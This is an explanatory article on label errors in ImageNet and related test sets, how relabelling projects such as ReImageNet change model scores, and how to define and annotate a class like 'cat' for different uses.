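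*Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) still describes the drop as unexplained. Wrong or missing labels may account for some of it. When Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed 100 of ViT-3B's apparent mistakes on ImageNetV2, they judged that 47 were not mistakes, about the same proportion as on the original images. But apparent mistakes were more common on ImageNetV2, so a similar proportion amounts to a larger share of its images.

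### ReImageNet's counts and scoring rule

ReImageNet, which Volkov and colleagues published in August 2026, covers all 50,000 validation images. Their annotators recorded every object on ImageNet's list that stood out when they first looked at an image.

| Valid labels for the image | Original label among them | Original label not among them |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28,685 (57.4%) | 2,763 (5.5%) |
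| Several | 15,279 (30.6%) | 1,387 (2.8%) |
| None | – | 1,886 (3.8%) |

The last column adds up to 6,036 wrong labels, or about 12%. This includes the 3.8% of images that show nothing on the list, for which no answer could be right. Several labels are valid for 33.3% of the images. Top-1 scoring assumes that every image has exactly one valid label and that it is the recorded one, but this is true of only 57% of them.

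Volkov and colleagues score a model's answer *p* for image *i* as follows:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{|I \setminus N|}\sum_{i \in I \setminus N} \left[\,p_i \in L_i^{*}\,\right], \qquad L_i^{*} = L_i \cup \{\,b : \{a,b\} \in E \text{ for some } a \in L_i\,\}$$

*I* is the set of images, and *N* is the subset with no valid label, which the formula excludes. *L* is an image's list of valid labels. *E* is a list of pairs that mean the same thing, such as "laptop" and "notebook", so that either name counts as correct. The bracket equals 1 if the model's answer is in *L*, as extended by the pairs in *E*, and 0 otherwise. One validation image shows a Persian cat and a carton, so both "Persian cat" and "carton" count as correct answers for it.

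The table compares accuracy on the 48,114 images with at least one valid label.

| Model | How it connects pictures to ImageNet's classes | Original labels | ReImageNet | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Describes the picture in words | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | Matches the picture to class names | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 |
| DINOv3 | Finds the most similar training images and uses their labels | 86.49% | 87.69% | +1.20 |
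| EfficientNetV2 | Trained on ImageNet's labels | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 |
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet's labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |

### Why models trained on the old labels gain least

Relabelling a test set affects a model's score in three ways. The model gains credit for right answers on images whose original label was wrong, and for naming a valid object other than the recorded one. It loses credit where it had matched a wrong label. The published percentages are enough to calculate the first effect and the net effect of the other two.

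| Number of images (approximate) | GPT-5.4 | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the original label | 34,902 | 43,943 |
| Right answers where the original label was wrong | +1,831 | +1,396 |
| Other valid answers, minus matches to wrong labels | +623 | −1,372 |
| Right answers under ReImageNet | 37,356 | 43,967 |

Nearly 1,400 of EVA-02's answers that were wrong under the old labels were correct under the new ones. Almost as many changed from correct to wrong because EVA-02 had repeated errors in the old labels, so its accuracy rose by only 0.05 points. GPT-5.4 had repeated few of those errors, so it lost little from the change and gained overall.

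GPT-5.4 also had more room to improve, because it started almost 19 points lower. The three models in the middle of the earlier table started within 0.6 points of one another, but SigLIP 2, which did not use ImageNet's labels to classify, gained about twice as much as DINOv3 and EfficientNetV2, which did. Exposure to the old labels therefore seems to affect the gain independently of the starting score.

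The new labels may favour some models too. Volkov's annotators could see suggestions from OpenCLIP, a model of the same general type as SigLIP 2, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these may have influenced the annotators. If an annotator accepted a doubtful suggestion, models that tend to choose the same label would score higher.

Another of their tests used 323 images with several valid labels in which everything that immediately caught the annotators' attention belonged to one class. They accepted only that class as correct. GPT-5.4 scored 79.6% and EVA-02 74.3%. The sample is small, so each score has a standard error of over two percentage points, but EVA-02's large lead still disappears when the correct label is what people notice first rather than what someone searched for in 2012.

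### Why the new scores don't continue the old ones

GPT-5.4 gave the same answers both times, so its rise from 72.54% to 77.64% reflects the new scoring rule rather than a better model. Scores under the new rule also can't be compared with those in older papers. For the image that shows both a Persian cat and a carton, a model that chooses at random between "Persian cat" and "carton" has a 50% chance of matching the original label but is always right under ReImageNet. The new scores also leave out the 1,886 images with no valid label, which older papers included.

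More valid labels do not necessarily make an image easier to classify. Volkov and colleagues found roughly the same accuracy on images with two labels as on those with six or more, probably because images with many labels show complicated scenes with many small objects.

To give each picture a single right answer again, they cut out regions that each contain exactly one labelled object. They enlarged each region as far as possible without touching another object, and skipped objects whose boxes overlapped. This would exclude a cat sitting in a carton but could keep a cat beside one. On the 38,628 regions, EVA-02's accuracy was 77.8%, about 14 points below its score on whole images, and SigLIP 2's was 78.9%. The scores are lower partly because supervised models are trained on whole photographs, not cropped regions.

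### Models that answer in words

A multimodal language model can label a picture in free text, such as "a ginger kitten asleep", instead of choosing from ImageNet's thousand classes. Someone must then decide which class the text matches. Kisel and colleagues compared ways of making this match in their March 2026 study of such models, using new labels for 31,250 validation images from 625 classes.

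One scoring method lets the model describe the picture freely and finds the class name closest in meaning, using a separate program that turns phrases into lists of numbers. Another gives the model all 1,000 names and counts any answer not on the list as wrong. A third also gives the full list but converts answers not on it to the nearest name. On the original labels, the model LLaVA-OneVision scored 62.0% with the first method, 43.4% with the second and 52.7% with the third. These differences are larger than the effect of correcting the labels. Multiple-choice questions with four options inflated scores further, and replacing random wrong options with ones that a classifier tends to confuse with the right answer lowered accuracy by 10 to 15%.

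Correcting the labels again raised the accuracy of the multimodal models most. PaliGemma 2 rose from 37.1% to 47.9% and GPT-4o from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02 fell slightly from 90.13% to 90.04%. EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7.

A difference in scoring inflates some of these gains. Kisel and colleagues counted every answer as correct on the 1,345 images with no valid label, whereas ReImageNet leaves such images out. Counting those answers as correct could account for up to 4.3 points of PaliGemma 2's 10.8-point gain. It hardly affects the comparison between GPT-4o and EVA-02, which score 81.6% and 89.6% without those images, a gap of 8.0 points. GPT-4o's 82.4% is also not directly comparable with GPT-5.4's 77.6% in ReImageNet, because the two studies used different images, methods of converting answers, and rules for images without a valid label.

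The order of the models nearly reverses on images where the original label was wrong and only one other label was valid. InternVL3.5, eleventh of the 13 models overall, came first with 39.0%. EVA-02, first overall, came twelfth with 26.8%.

### Errors in test sets derived from ImageNet

Many other test sets use ImageNet's classes with new pictures. Volkov and colleagues estimated how many of their labels are wrong without having people check them. They looked at images for which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer. On ImageNet's validation images, such a shared answer was wrong by the new labels only 2% to 5% of the time, depending on the classes involved. If the two models contradict another test set's labels more often than this, they attribute the excess to wrong labels. For ImageNetV2, the two models agreed on 6,801 images, and the calculation is

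$$(0.1115 - 0.0474) \times 6{,}801 \approx 436$$

| Test set | Shared answers wrong on ImageNet | Shared answers that contradict this set's labels | Estimated minimum of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original procedure | 4.74% | 11.15% | 436 of 10,000 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that fooled a classifier | 2.57% | 14.80% | 433 of 7,500 |
| ImageNet-R, drawings, toys and other depictions | 2.97% | 4.99% | 456 of 30,000 |
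| ImageNet-Sketch, sketches | 4.74% | 13.38% | 2,861 of 50,889 |
| ObjectNet, household objects photographed on request | 5.30% | 8.96% | 436 of 18,574 |
| CounterAnimal, animal photographs | 1.95% | 4.76% | 293 of 13,334 |

These figures are lower bounds, as Volkov and colleagues call them, only if the two models make the same mistakes no more often on the new pictures than on ImageNet's. That is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose makers chose pictures that a classifier had got wrong, and for sketches, which give a model less information. Two models could easily give the same wrong answer for a rough drawing of a lynx.

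### Hard pictures or wrong labels?

When models score too well on a test, researchers often build a harder one from the pictures that models still get wrong. A mislabelled picture is very likely to be among them. If a photograph of a tiger is labelled "tiger cat", every classifier that recognises the tiger is marked wrong, so the picture looks hard.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect with ReImageNet's labels. Of the 50,000 validation images, 1,892 defeated all 66 classifiers that had trained on ImageNet. Leaving out those on which the annotators were unsure, 61% of these images had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. (The overall figure is a little below 12% because Guo set aside every unsure case.)

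The relationship behind this is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

where π is the share of wrong labels at the start, *f* is the share of images that every classifier fails, *c* is the share of wrongly labelled images that every classifier fails, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the images left. Here π is 11.1%, *f* is 3.8% and θ is 61%, so *c* must be about 21%. The same arithmetic gives about 1.7% for correctly labelled images. A wrongly labelled image was therefore about 12 times as likely to end up in the "hard" set.

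About 26% of the set had correct labels but showed several objects, so those images were not hard in the intended sense either. Only 11% had a correct label and showed a single object that no model named correctly.

Guo also examined ImageNet-Hard, a published test whose makers kept images that CLIP failed to classify in any of 324 zoomed-in crops. About half of its images come from ImageNet, and for 32% of those, every answer the test accepts is wrong. By contrast, one person who labelled a sample of ImageNet-A without seeing any model's answers found about 10% of the labels wrong, no more than in ImageNet. ImageNet-A's makers had limited the classifiers to 200 classes and, after the classifiers failed, had asked people to select clear images of single objects.

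ImageNet-Hard also includes ObjectNet photographs, and the same person judged the labels wrong on 66% of those sampled. But ObjectNet's labels come from the instructions given to the photographers, and Guo notes that a label judged wrong may correctly name an object that nobody could recognise from the picture.

How much correcting ImageNet-Hard's labels changes measured accuracy depends on the scoring rule. If ReImageNet's labels are accepted as well as the original ones, the best model's accuracy rises from 62.5% to 70.5%. If the scoring accepts only what ReImageNet's annotators found in the picture, and leaves out pictures where they found none of the listed categories, its accuracy rises from 64.3% to 65.3%. Under this stricter rule, the model gains credit for 26% of its former errors but loses credit for 13% of its former successes, where its answer had matched an original label for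 something that wasn't in the picture. The ranking of the models changes little, and those in the top ten move by at most two places.

Guo tried two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as judges of the labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. On 292 randomly chosen validation images, the models flagged 47% of the labels that ReImageNet's annotators had rejected, and the annotators had rejected 68% of the labels the models flagged. Using the human-made ReaL labels to flag errors instead caught 56% of the labels the annotators had rejected, but the annotators had rejected only 36% of the labels flagged this way. On ImageNet-A, the two models found only one of the errors that Guo's human annotator had identified.

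### Corrections are judgements too

If ImageNet's workers could be wrong, so can the people who correct them. In *Flaws of ImageNet*, Kisel and colleagues compared the corrections available in 2024 and found that only 33% of the validation images had identical labels in every study that had reviewed them. This sounds worse than it is. The 33% is a share of all 50,000 images, but only 57.2% had been reviewed by more than one study, and the others could show neither agreement nor disagreement. Among images with several reviews, the studies agreed on about

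$$\frac{33}{57.2} \approx 58\%$$

"Identical" is also a strict standard, because two studies that both accept "Persian cat" disagree if one also accepts "carton". For the corrections by Northcutt and colleagues, Kisel's team counted only unanimous decisions by the five workers, whereas the original study had used majority decisions. On the images with full agreement, the original label was correct nearly 94% of the time.

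A simpler question is whether the original label is right at all. Guo found that ReImageNet and ReaL give the same answer for 86% of the images. But most labels are right, so two sets of annotators would often agree by luck. ReImageNet rejects 11.1% of the labels and ReaL 15.7%. If they had chosen those labels independently, they would still have agreed on

$$0.889 \times 0.843 + 0.111 \times 0.157 \approx 77\%$$

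of the images. From the same figures, both reject about 6.4% of the labels, which is well over half of those ReImageNet rejects but less than half of those ReaL does. The evidence against that 6.4% is much stronger than the evidence against the rest.

These disagreements greatly affect scores. Volkov and colleagues scored the same models with several sets of corrected labels, leaving out the images that had no valid label in each set.

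| Corrected labels | Original labels rejected | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and co-workers | 2.3% | 96.3% | 78.2% |
| ReImageNet | 8.6% | 91.4% | 77.6% |
| ReaL | 9.7% | 91.4% | 77.5% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 15.3% | 84.7% | 73.9% |

The first and last sets cover only 20,000 and 10,000 images, but the choice of images doesn't explain the differences, because EVA-02 gets about 91% on each of these groups when scored with ReImageNet's labels. Its score depends mainly on how many of the original labels the correctors rejected, as we would expect, since it learned from such labels.

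Rejecting more labels does not make a correction more thorough. Tsipras's annotators, who were not experts, replaced the original label with a single different one on 1,327 images. EVA-02 was correct on 16% of these images when scored against their labels and on 77% when scored against ReImageNet's. ReImageNet's annotators must have agreed with the original label on many of these images. They were not wildlife experts either, so their decisions about snakes or small spotted cats deserve less trust than their decisions about tigers.

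The corrections involve different kinds of judgement. Anyone who looks can confirm that a tiger is not a house cat, but whether a carton belongs on the list depends on what the annotators notice. Both corrections change a model's score in the same way.

Large differences between models remain when the labels change. EVA-02 beats GPT-5.4 under all four sets of labels, by 11 to 18 points. Small differences are less stable. EfficientNetV2 is 0.3 points ahead of SigLIP 2 on the original labels but 0.8 points behind on ReImageNet's, so which model looks better at recognising things depends on the labels used.

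## How should "cat" be defined and labelled for a given use?

No single definition of "cat" suits everyone, because some people want plush cats included and others don't. It therefore makes sense to base the definition on what the labels are for. The table compares three uses: searching a family's photo album, running a pet door that admits one household's cat, and surveying European wildcats with automatic cameras.

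| | Photo album | Pet door | Wildcat survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| What "cat" means | Whatever the family would call a cat | One particular animal | A European wildcat, with a stated limit for hybrids |
| What the label must record | Whether there is a cat, and whether it is only a toy or drawing | Which animal is at the door | Coat features, place, time and any DNA result |
| Who or what can supply it | The family | The owner, or the cat's microchip | Trained observers, with hair samples as a check |
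| Costliest error | Missing a picture | Shutting out the household's cat | Recording a house cat as a wildcat |

The perceptual definition suits the family album because people search for what they remember seeing. The family can also label pictures that a stranger couldn't, such as one where the cat is a dark blur under the sofa.

None of the three definitions works for the pet door, because they all describe a kind of animal and the door has to recognise one particular animal. If the household's pet were the dog that everyone takes for a cat, the door should open for it. The owner can easily supply correctly labelled pictures of the pet, but can't know which neighbours' cats or foxes will turn up. A door that reads the pet's microchip avoids the problem because it doesn't need photographs.

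The costs of the errors also determine how sure a program should be before it answers yes. Let *p* be the probability that a picture fits the definition, *F* the cost of a wrong yes and *M* the cost of a wrong no. Answering yes is cheaper when

$$(1-p)F < pM, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If missing a cat picture in an album is ten times as bad as showing an unwanted picture, the program should answer "cat" whenever *p*, the probability that this label is correct, is above 9%. If a false wildcat record is twenty times as bad as a missed wildcat, the program should answer "wildcat" only when *p* is above 95%. Top-1 accuracy gives both errors the same weight, so it is a poor guide for either use.

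### What a wildcat survey should record

False records matter in a survey because house cats can easily outnumber wildcats. Suppose the cameras photograph 1,000 house cats and 50 wildcats, and observers recognise 90% of the wildcats but mistake 2% of the house cats for wildcats. They would make 45 correct wildcat records and 20 false ones, so 31% of the records would be wrong. Gooliaff and Hodges (2018), in *Measuring agreement among experts in classifying camera images of similar species*, warn that even low error rates can distort estimates of where a species lives.

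Surveyors should record the features they saw as well as their verdict. *Spatial Ecology and Diel Activity of European Wildcat (Felis silvestris)* lists the seven coat features in Kitchener's scoring scheme, including a blunt tail tip, distinct tail bands and a line down the back that stops at the base of the tail. A cat usually needs at least 19 of the 21 points to count as a wildcat, but *Endoparasites of European Wildcats (Felis silvestris) in Greece* required more than 19. There are 36 combinations of scores that total at least 19, and 28 of them total exactly 19. Real cats won't be spread evenly over these combinations, but the choice of limit could still change many verdicts. Surveyors who kept all seven scores could apply either limit later.

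A survey that estimates the number of wildcats also has to tell them apart. *Spatial capture–recapture with multiple noninvasive marks* did this using the position of stripes and spots and the shape of the tail rings. DNA from hair can provide evidence of ancestry that coat markings can't. In *The wildcat (Felis s. silvestris) in the Mediterranean forest*, researchers placed cameras 3 to 5 metres from sampling stakes and collected hair for genetic work. DNA evidence still requires judgement. In *Hybridization between Felis silvestris silvestris and Felis silvestris catus*, only one French cat was classified as a hybrid in all six analyses.

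### How ReImageNet's annotators worked

Volkov and colleagues did not design ReImageNet for a single use, but their working method would suit many projects. They recruited seven annotators aged 16 to 50, including dog and car enthusiasts but no experts in the difficult classes. One lead annotator stayed for the whole project and had to understand some machine learning, because renaming a class affects models' scores.

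The annotators first learned how to handle overlapping classes. If one class contained another, as "tub" contains "bathtub", they chose the narrower one. If one object was part of another, such as the space bar on a keyboard, they labelled both. They then practised on classes chosen to be difficult. The researchers checked the results and gave feedback and more practice to anyone who fell short.

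Volkov and colleagues divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, with a median of seven classes per group. They started from WordNet's hierarchy and revised it heavily by hand. Grouping makes overlaps easier to notice. For example, an annotator who handles "tabby" and "tiger cat" together can see that both names fit the same animal.

Before labelling a group, the annotator looked through the pictures in each class, consulted sources such as Wikipedia and iNaturalist, and noted the features that identified the class. The annotator then wrote a working definition in a shared table. WordNet defines one class as an ear of grain, but most of its pictures show corn. The annotators and researchers settled conflicts like this in a group chat.

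Only then did the annotators label individual pictures. They drew a box around each object, chose its class and added any attributes that applied. Besides "rendition" for toys and drawings, the attributes were:

- "reflection", for something seen in a mirror or in water
- "text-recognition", for something identifiable only by reading words in the picture
- "crowd", for five or more things of the same class in one box
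- "dominant", for something a viewer notices immediately

The software suggested boxes and classes, which annotators could ignore. An annotator who couldn't decide clicked "Not sure" and could list the possible classes.

The researchers occasionally gave several annotators the same pictures without telling them. Comparing these control sets showed which annotators needed more guidance and which cases the rules didn't cover. When Volkov and colleagues published, annotators were still making a second pass through the pictures with the final rules, resolving the "Not sure" cases and adding attributes that hadn't existed during the first pass.

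### Why the rules kept changing

Volkov and colleagues had planned to write the rules in advance. They assumed that earlier studies had found enough of ImageNet's problems to do this, and that trained annotators who could ask questions would then produce reliable labels. They report that neither assumption held, because questions in the chat and control sets kept revealing new cases. They add that paid crowd work makes it difficult to change the rules during labelling, since the organisers have to finish the instructions before the work begins.

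Changing the rules partway through leaves the earlier pictures labelled under the old rules, so the second pass is essential. A mistake in a shared definition can also affect every picture in a class. Better rules can't supply information that is missing from a picture. For example, two pictures show people with white cream on their skin. The annotators labelled one as body paint, because the background looked like a festival, and the other as sunscreen, because the person was on a beach. Volkov and colleagues admit that either label could fit either picture.

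They didn't test the steps separately, so their results don't show how much each one helped. There is still a strong case for writing definitions after looking at the pictures, because few people would think to write a rule about tigers in the "tiger cat" class without having seen them there.

### Experts and crowds

For *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists* (2015), Van Horn, Branson and colleagues gave the same bird quizzes to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and to unpaid birdwatchers. When choosing among 37 kinds of bird, a single birdwatcher was more accurate than the majority vote of ten paid workers, which was wrong more than 30% of the time. The birdwatchers were also faster, taking about 8 seconds per picture compared with 19. The two groups were equally good at marking parts of the bird's body.

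Van Horn and colleagues doubted that a more sophisticated method than majority voting, such as Dawid and Skene's, would close the gap, though it might have narrowed it. For cats, this suggests paying a crowd to find the animal in the picture and asking breeders to name the breed.

Expert labels mattered less for training. Van Horn and colleagues trained classifiers on Flickr search results for 40 species. Accuracy was 78% both with all 6,475 pictures and with the 5,257 that experts had approved. Requiring five workers' votes left only 1,277 pictures, and accuracy fell to 68%. The unfiltered pictures worked well partly because 81% of them were already correct. Van Horn and colleagues concluded that a clean test set matters more than clean training labels, so a project with little expert time should use it on the test set.

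Experts also disagree, as Gooliaff and Hodges found when they asked people experienced with bobcats and Canada lynx to identify them in camera images. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here *P* is how often two experts agree and *P*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. If there were only two possible answers and the experts gave each half the time, *P*ₑ would be 0.5 and *P* would be 0.82, so two experts would disagree on nearly one picture in five.

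A reply, *Reassessing the success of experts and nonexperts*, argues that most camera images clearly show the features that separate the two species. It tested 56 students on 40 sets of photographs. However, the answers counted as correct came from three experienced people who had also judged from images. If those three shared a misconception, students who also held it would have scored well.

### Asking about visible features

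Annotators may agree more if they answer questions about what they can see instead of choosing a name. Diao and Giunchiglia (2026), in *Crowdsourcing of Real-world Image Annotation via Visual Properties*, describe four Open Images pictures labelled "Brown Bear", which show a real bear, a toy, a cartoon and someone who seems to be in a bear costume. A first question such as "Is this a living animal?" would separate the real bear from the others, and would also separate real cats from toy or cartoon ones.

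Diao and Giunchiglia tested the idea on 1,200 pictures of birds, vehicles and musical instruments. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| What annotators worked from | Agreement | Minutes per 50 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Class names | 0.912 | 4.12 |
| Class names arranged from general to specific | 0.937 | 5.08 |
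| Visible features arranged from general to specific | 0.974 | 5.47 |

Labelling took about a third longer with visible features than with names alone, but disagreement fell from 8.8% to 2.6% of the chance level. Annotators who worked from names alone earned £1 per task and the others earned £1.50, so pay may explain some of the difference. Pay can't explain the rise in agreement from 0.937 to 0.974, because it was the same for both.

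Agreement doesn't guarantee that the labels are right, since everyone could agree that a tiger has a striped coat. Diao and Giunchiglia selected pictures with one clear main object, so their results provide little evidence about blurry ones. They report that eight neural networks scored higher with feature-based labels, but they apparently tested each network on the same kind of labels it was trained on. The scores may be higher partly because feature-based labels are easier to predict.

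### Looking for borderline cases

Someone has to think of the toy and the costume before writing a question about them. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool to help with this, based partly on interviews with five content moderation experts. The user enters a rough description, and a language model suggests narrower categories to include or exclude, with sample pictures. For "cat", these might be kittens, lions and cat toys.

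The tool then searches for pictures that only just fit or only just miss the definition and shows them in small batches, each covering one kind of unclear case. The user labels the pictures and can give reasons for the labels. A language model writes several revised definitions, and the tool keeps the one that best reproduces all the user's labels so far.

Nine people each spent one 90-minute session with the tool and another revising a definition by hand with the help of an image search engine. The concepts were "healthy food" and "paid to play", which covers images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. Each person then labelled 200 new pictures. Wang and colleagues compared these labels with a model's answers using the F1 score:

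$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, *P*, is the share of pictures the model accepted that the person also accepted. Recall, *R*, is the share of pictures the person accepted that the model also accepted.

| Method and concept | F1 with first description | F1 with revised definition |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, "paid to play" | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Tool, "healthy food" | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| By hand, "paid to play" | 0.43 | 0.51 |
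| By hand, "healthy food" | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The tool helped with both concepts, but each average comes from only a few people, and the two groups for "healthy food" had very different starting scores. The participants' comments are more persuasive than these averages. One participant who had searched by hand said that "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions".

The improvement would not suit every use. For "healthy food", the tool raised precision from 0.33 to 0.44 but lowered recall from 0.99 to 0.84. Someone searching an album might prefer the first description, which missed almost nothing. A tool used to define "cat" should therefore choose definitions by how much each kind of error matters for the intended use, rather than by F1.

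### Models as annotators

Multimodal language models can label pictures far more cheaply than people. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, used Qwen3-VL to label everyday photographs at an estimated thousandth of the cost of human labelling. The labels were 50% to 80% as good as people's, but classifiers trained on them typically did over 90% as well as those trained on human labels. The model was good at labelling common, clearly named things such as people and guitars, and poor with ambiguous names such as "mask" and "marker".

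How the question was asked made a large difference. On one dataset of common objects, a version of the model that chose from a list of names found 95% of the labelled objects, but 34% of its answers were wrong. With a separate yes-or-no question for each name, it found 92%, and 24% of its answers were wrong. Xie and colleagues combined the two methods and clarified the names, for example by listing similar things that a name did not cover. "Tiger cat" might become "a striped house cat, not a tiger". With both changes, the model found 89%, and 16% of its answers were wrong.

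Models do worse when a distinction requires expert knowledge. Kisel and colleagues tested several models on 159 expert-labelled pictures of animals in the weasel family. GPT-4o identified all 26 weasels, all 65 domestic ferrets and 38 of the 40 minks, but only 5 of the 28 polecats. The European polecat is the ferret's wild ancestor, and the two can interbreed. GPT-4o may have recognised every ferret partly because it also called polecats ferrets. EVA-02 identified 23 of the polecats but only 39 of the ferrets. A wildcat survey could have the same trouble telling wildcats from house cats.

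The other pictures in a request can also influence a model's answers. When Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o ten pictures at a time, its answers matched ImageNet's labels for 75.8% of pictures in mixed batches and 86.0% in batches from a single class. In single-class batches, it often gave every picture the same label. Sending it the results of a search for cats would repeat a problem that CIFAR-10's makers warned their students about.

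Kisel and colleagues also checked their trained annotators' labels against GPT-4o's answers, using pictures whose original ImageNet label the annotators had rejected. The annotators saw four answers in random order, without knowing their sources: GPT-4o's, SigLIP 2's, ImageNet's and their own team's earlier answer. The table covers the roughly 1,500 pictures on which GPT-4o had disagreed with the team. Some of its figures are calculated from the published totals.

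| Annotators' decision | Pictures with one label | Pictures with several labels |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the earlier answer with GPT-4o's | 34.1% | 5.7% |
| Combined the two | 18.5% | 43.8% |
| Kept at least part of the earlier answer, without GPT-4o's | 30.9% | 47.5% |
| Chose something else | 16.5% | 3.0% |

The annotators therefore accepted or added GPT-4o's answer about half the time. For 16.5% of the single-label pictures, they kept neither GPT-4o's answer nor their own.

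These were about 5% of the pictures in the study, and among the hardest, so the result doesn't mean that trained annotators are wrong half the time. It suggests that a model is useful for finding labels to recheck. Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, may do better, but in Guo's test two much newer ones still missed more than half of the labels that ReImageNet's annotators had rejected.

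### Scoring models on labels they helped to write

After this second look, GPT-4o's accuracy on the pictures with rejected ImageNet labels rose from about 34% to 55%. The model's answers were the same, but the annotators had changed labels after seeing those answers. Many of the changes were probably corrections, but in other cases the annotators may have accepted the model's plausible mistakes. Both kinds of change raise the score.

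For example, suppose models A and B each classify 85% of pictures correctly. Annotators see A's suggestions, accept all the correct ones, and also accept a fifth of the wrong ones. The labels then contain A's mistakes on 3% of the pictures, so A scores 88%. If B is right about 85% of those pictures and never makes the same mistakes as A, it loses about 2.6 points and scores 82.4%, well below A, although the two models are equally accurate.

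Kisel and colleagues hid the source of each answer so that annotators would not trust a famous model more, but annotators could still accept a plausible mistake. In ReImageNet's second pass, annotators see suggestions from multimodal models that Kisel and colleagues had tested. Readers will therefore need to be especially cautious about how those models, and closely related ones, score on the final labels. Volkov and colleagues warn that a benchmark labelled by the models it tests may measure consistency with those models' training instead of real ability.

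One safeguard is to have different annotators label a random sample without a model's suggestions and compare their labels with the existing ones. A better one, where possible, is to use information that no model influenced, such as an owner's knowledge of the pet or a DNA test of a wildcat's hair.

### A definition for the photo album

A family could give its annotators, human or machine, the following definition:

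> The label "cat" applies to a picture that shows any part of a real domestic cat, including kittens, hairless breeds and pets with some wild ancestry. If someone in the family knows what the animal was, that knowledge decides the label, and the picture also gets the label "hard to see" if a stranger couldn't recognise the animal. "Wild cat" applies to lions, oncillas and other wild members of the cat family, and "cat likeness" applies to toys, drawings, statues and costumes. "Not sure" applies if nobody knows and the picture doesn't make it clear.

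This is how it handles the six photographs from the start:

| Photograph | Label | What the annotator needs |
|---|---|---|
| A clear house cat | "Cat" | The picture |
| A lion | "Wild cat" | The picture |
| A striped South American wildcat | "Wild cat", or "cat" if nobody recognises the species | A zoo's sign, or an expert |
| A plush cat | "Cat likeness" | The picture |
| A dark blur that was in fact a cat | "Cat", "hard to see" | Someone who was there |
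| A dog that looks like a cat | None of these labels, or "cat" if nobody knows the dog | The dog's owner |

The definition can still produce a wrong label for the wildcat and the dog, but neither mistake matters much in an album, because someone who remembers the animal as a cat will search for "cat" and find it. The "hard to see" label lets the family test a program separately on clear pictures, so that missing a blurred cat doesn't count as failing to recognise an ordinary one.

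The family should try the definition on a few dozen of their pictures before labelling the rest. They would probably soon find a case that the definition doesn't settle, such as a cat on a television screen. The cat is real, but they may not want it among pictures of their own pets. They should add whichever rule they choose to the definition and recheck the pictures they have already labelled against it.
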